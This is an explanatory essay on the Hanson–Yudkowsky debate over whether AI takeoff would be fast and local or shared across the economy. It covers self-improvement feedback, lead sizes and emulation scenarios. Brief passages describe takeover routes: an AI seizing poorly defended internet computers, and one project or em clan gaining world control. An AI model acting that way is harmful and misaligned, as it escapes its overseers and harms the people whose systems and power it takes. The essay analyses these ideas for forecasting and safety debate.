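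## How does the lecture bear on Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky about fast takeoff?

Hanson's lecture describes what he expected instead of foom. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would change the world abruptly, but Yudkowsky expected one AI project to pull far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. It is uncertain whether Hanson mentioned Yudkowsky or foom at Google, but in 2008 he had argued against foom by describing the lecture's subject, an economy of brain emulations, which he said were the kind of AI he understood best.

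Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, a nonprofit that works on making very capable AI safe. He and Hanson debated foom in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought the result reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates. The institute later published the blog posts and a transcript as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

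Early in the debate, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%. They agreed that even the lower figure justified having some people work on the problem.

### Yudkowsky's case for foom

Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean a takeoff that took weeks or hours, not years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly make technological advances that would take humans decades. He later said his argument would still hold if the process took two years.

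Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a fast takeoff was that an AI could redesign its own way of thinking and use each improvement to find the next one. People have used their brains to develop farming, science and computers, but the basic design of the brain has hardly changed in that time.

Yudkowsky compared this feedback to reinvesting interest. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year earns $300 over 30 years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it at the same rate. Growth changes from y = mt, a straight line, to dy/dt = my, whose solution is an exponential curve. He used the equation to show why past trends might be a poor guide once the feedback begins, though he didn't think one so simple could describe a real AI.

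Feedback can also die out. If each neutron in a nuclear reaction leads to 1.0006 new ones, the number of neutrons grows about 400-fold in 10,000 rounds, but if each leads to only 0.9994, the number falls to about 1/400. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to stall or explode in much the same way, because steady, moderate growth would need diminishing returns of just the right strength. He gave the example of Eurisko, an early AI program that improved some of its own rules and then stalled.

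In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report included in the collection, Yudkowsky treated this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much extra intelligence an AI would get back by putting its intelligence into AI research. He looked to evolution for a lower bound. The human brain is only about three times as large as we would expect in a primate of our size, and evolution didn't need ever longer periods to produce each improvement. He inferred that returns had not diminished much up to the human level. That is some evidence about evolution's search for better brains, but little evidence of how hard the next improvements would be for an AI.

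Yudkowsky also imagined researchers who think a million times as fast as humans. They would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds, so it would be odd if they still took a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip. But they would have to wait for experiments and factories, as would Hanson's fast-thinking ems, whose economy would still take a month to double.

Yudkowsky had separate reasons to expect the gains to stay local. AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that they could rarely use each other's improvements. An AI might also get a sudden boost by renting a huge amount of computing power or taking over poorly defended computers on the internet.

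### Hanson's case against it

Hanson thought minds are powerful mainly because they contain a lot of useful knowledge and skills. He compared them to cities. Someone could build a city in the desert with a better layout than New York's, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the people already there and the things they do. An AI in a basement would likewise start far behind the rest of the world, however good its design.

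Hanson's favorite historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback was too weak because Engelbart's tools had left the team's brains unchanged. Still, the example shows that a team can understand a revolutionary technology years early and gain no lasting lead.

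Six weeks before his book came out, Hanson explained his doubts about fast takeoff to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker investigating AI risk. According to *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), his main reason was that the brain seems to consist of many different modules, so improving one does little for the whole. For example, if a task spends equal time in each of 20 modules, making one of them instantaneous saves only 5% of the time.

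Hanson saw the same pattern in business. Google's software gave it a big advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. During the Industrial Revolution, Europeans were better than others at producing innovations, but they needed to trade, so their innovations spread. For one AI to take over, it would have to manage without trade or cooperation in any area. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that a massive jump in growth was plausible in principle but very unlikely to come from a single AI.

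The hardest case for Hanson is the rise of humans, who left every other primate far behind. He attributed this to culture, arguing that once early humans could pass on enough knowledge, they advanced much faster than species that could neither copy them nor trade with them. Farmers had a smaller lead over foragers, many of whom learned to farm, and early industrialists had a smaller lead still. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a self-improving AI's rivals could learn from it, as many foragers learned from farmers, or would be left behind as other primates were.

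Hanson also doubted the mathematics of self-improvement. In real economies, dozens of things speed one another up, yet the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario needed more than 60 doublings of capability in about a week, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected that bringing an AI to the critical point would take some years, after which it would improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it could develop advanced nanotechnology.

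### How large a lead would one project need?

Suppose one project produces 0.1% of world output. To match everyone else's combined output, it needs about ten doublings relative to them, because 2^10 is about 1,000. If the project doubles every month while the others barely grow, this takes ten months. If the others double every two months, it takes 20 months. If everyone doubles every month, the project stays at 0.1%.

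This is why Hanson could forecast extremely fast growth without forecasting foom. The outcome depends on how many doubling times the leader spends growing faster than its rivals. With a three-month head start, the project would reach only about 0.8% of world output before the others began growing at the same rate, compared with about 80% for a one-year head start.

In 2008 Hanson wrote that the first project to produce a working emulation could hardly be much more than a year ahead. He was describing a stage when ems would still cost too much to replace workers. He expected competitors to rush in as soon as they heard the news, and he thought companies would need months or years to win approval for ems and learn how to sell them. A year's lead would be decisive if the economy were already doubling every month, so his argument requires most of the catching up to happen before growth speeds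 up.

### Could one em project take over?

The em scenario closely fits Hanson's side of the dispute. An em starts with everything a human worker knows, and Hanson thought this kind of accumulated knowledge mattered most. He expected most later savings to come from many small improvements. Em companies would still need suppliers, customers and regulators, and the leading company might make trillions of dollars without ruling the world.

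But the scenario also assumes that nobody can redesign an em's mind, which rules out Yudkowsky's main mechanism for fast takeoff. The scenario shows what a shared takeoff might look like but gives no reason to think that other kinds of AI would follow the same path. Yudkowsky doubted the assumption even for ems. Hanson expected engineers to make emulations run hundreds or thousands of times more efficiently, and Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could do so without driving the ems insane could probably make them smarter too.

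Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, described how ems could give one group control without any redesign. A project could scan a few skilled people with shared aims, make millions of copies and buy up much of the world's computing hardware. It could keep the copies loyal by testing them and regularly restoring earlier versions. Shulman doubted that a US or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private company.

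Hanson answered that companies would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and that copies would quarrel as twins and political factions do. He admitted that a powerful dictator might run such a project. His later book makes the reply about quarreling harder to accept, because he expects members of a clan to trust one another more than family members do. Competition among hundreds of clans would limit any one clan's power. But if the cell models arrived last, when hardware was already cheap, the first laboratory to finish them might fill much of that hardware with a single clan before other laboratories had any ems.

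### How the 2008 predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written after the release of GPT-4, compares the predictions in the debate with what happened and gives Hanson a slight advantage overall.

| Question | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, lead to capable AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI come before emulations? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
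| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who gave hardware more weight |

Some of these scores are disputable. Commenters pointed out that developers mostly train new models from scratch and that two language models have no good way to exchange their internal knowledge. One commenter gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting very general AI designs and Hanson credit for expecting large, expensive projects that sell their products to the world.

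Evidence on the importance of human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play superhuman Go without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky counted in his favor. Language models, which are much more general, learned from much of what people have written. That fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge, but it also shows how quickly an AI can absorb knowledge that people have written down. None of these predictions directly tests what happens when an AI can do AI research better than people can.

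In 2022 Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which probably made Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008. He thought the AI researcher Paul Christiano had become the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

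Alexander's judgment is fair for the prediction that emulations would come first. But Hanson's arguments about copying and trade don't depend on ems, and some apply more clearly to today's AI companies. Hanson's forecast was more abrupt than Christiano's. If doubling times fell from 15 years to one month within a few years, the economy might not complete a four-year doubling before it began doubling every month.

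### Hanson's later views

Hanson has kept his low estimate of the chance of foom, telling AI Impacts in 2019 that it was possible but that people overestimated its likelihood. He considered AlphaGo, the earlier Go program that beat a human champion, an unusually large advance, but no larger than others in the past 70 years of computing. He said he would reconsider if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence that human brains differ in important ways from other primmates' brains in their design.

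In March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson returned to the subject in *AI risk, again*. In an interview with Hanania that year, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance that a fast takeoff would end the world at less than 1%. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he argued that a fast takeoff requires a very large jump in technology, an advance that improves abilities broadly, and a project that keeps a powerful technology secret for a long time, all of which are rare.

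If each of these had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together once in a thousand cases. But they may not be independent. As a reader of the essay pointed out, an AI that could improve itself might produce both the large jump and the broad improvement. It might also help its makers keep the secret. Broad improvement can also occur without secrecy. The transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, improved AI for text, images and speech, but its inventors at Google published it in 2017 and competitors soon adopted it.

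Although Hanson doubts foom, he said in Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview ten years after the book, that more capable AI would eventually dominate the world, just as farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers. He thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants and cares more that they live worthwhile lives than that they share his values. He still saw "a substantial chance" that ems would be the first human-level AI, but feared they would arrive later than he had hoped.

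### What would count as evidence for foom?

AI could do a large part of AI research without causing a fast takeoff. If it did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. If it did 99% of the work instantly, research would go 100 times as fast, because people would have only 1% left to do.

A sharp acceleration in AI progress would count against Hanson's long timelines, which assume that progress will continue at roughly its past pace, but it would not by itself support foom. The acceleration might come from companies spending more on computing power, and if they all sped up together, none would gain a lead.

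The gap between the leading project and its rivals therefore matters more to this dispute than the pace of progress does. A close race would fit Hanson's picture of a competitive industry. But companies can withhold their strongest models, so outsiders may not see the largest gap.

A close race would not rule out foom later, because Yudkowsky expected the leader to pull away only after its AI became good enough at improving itself. A three-week lead means little when models take months to improve substantially, but if capability doubled every week, it would put the leader eight times ahead.
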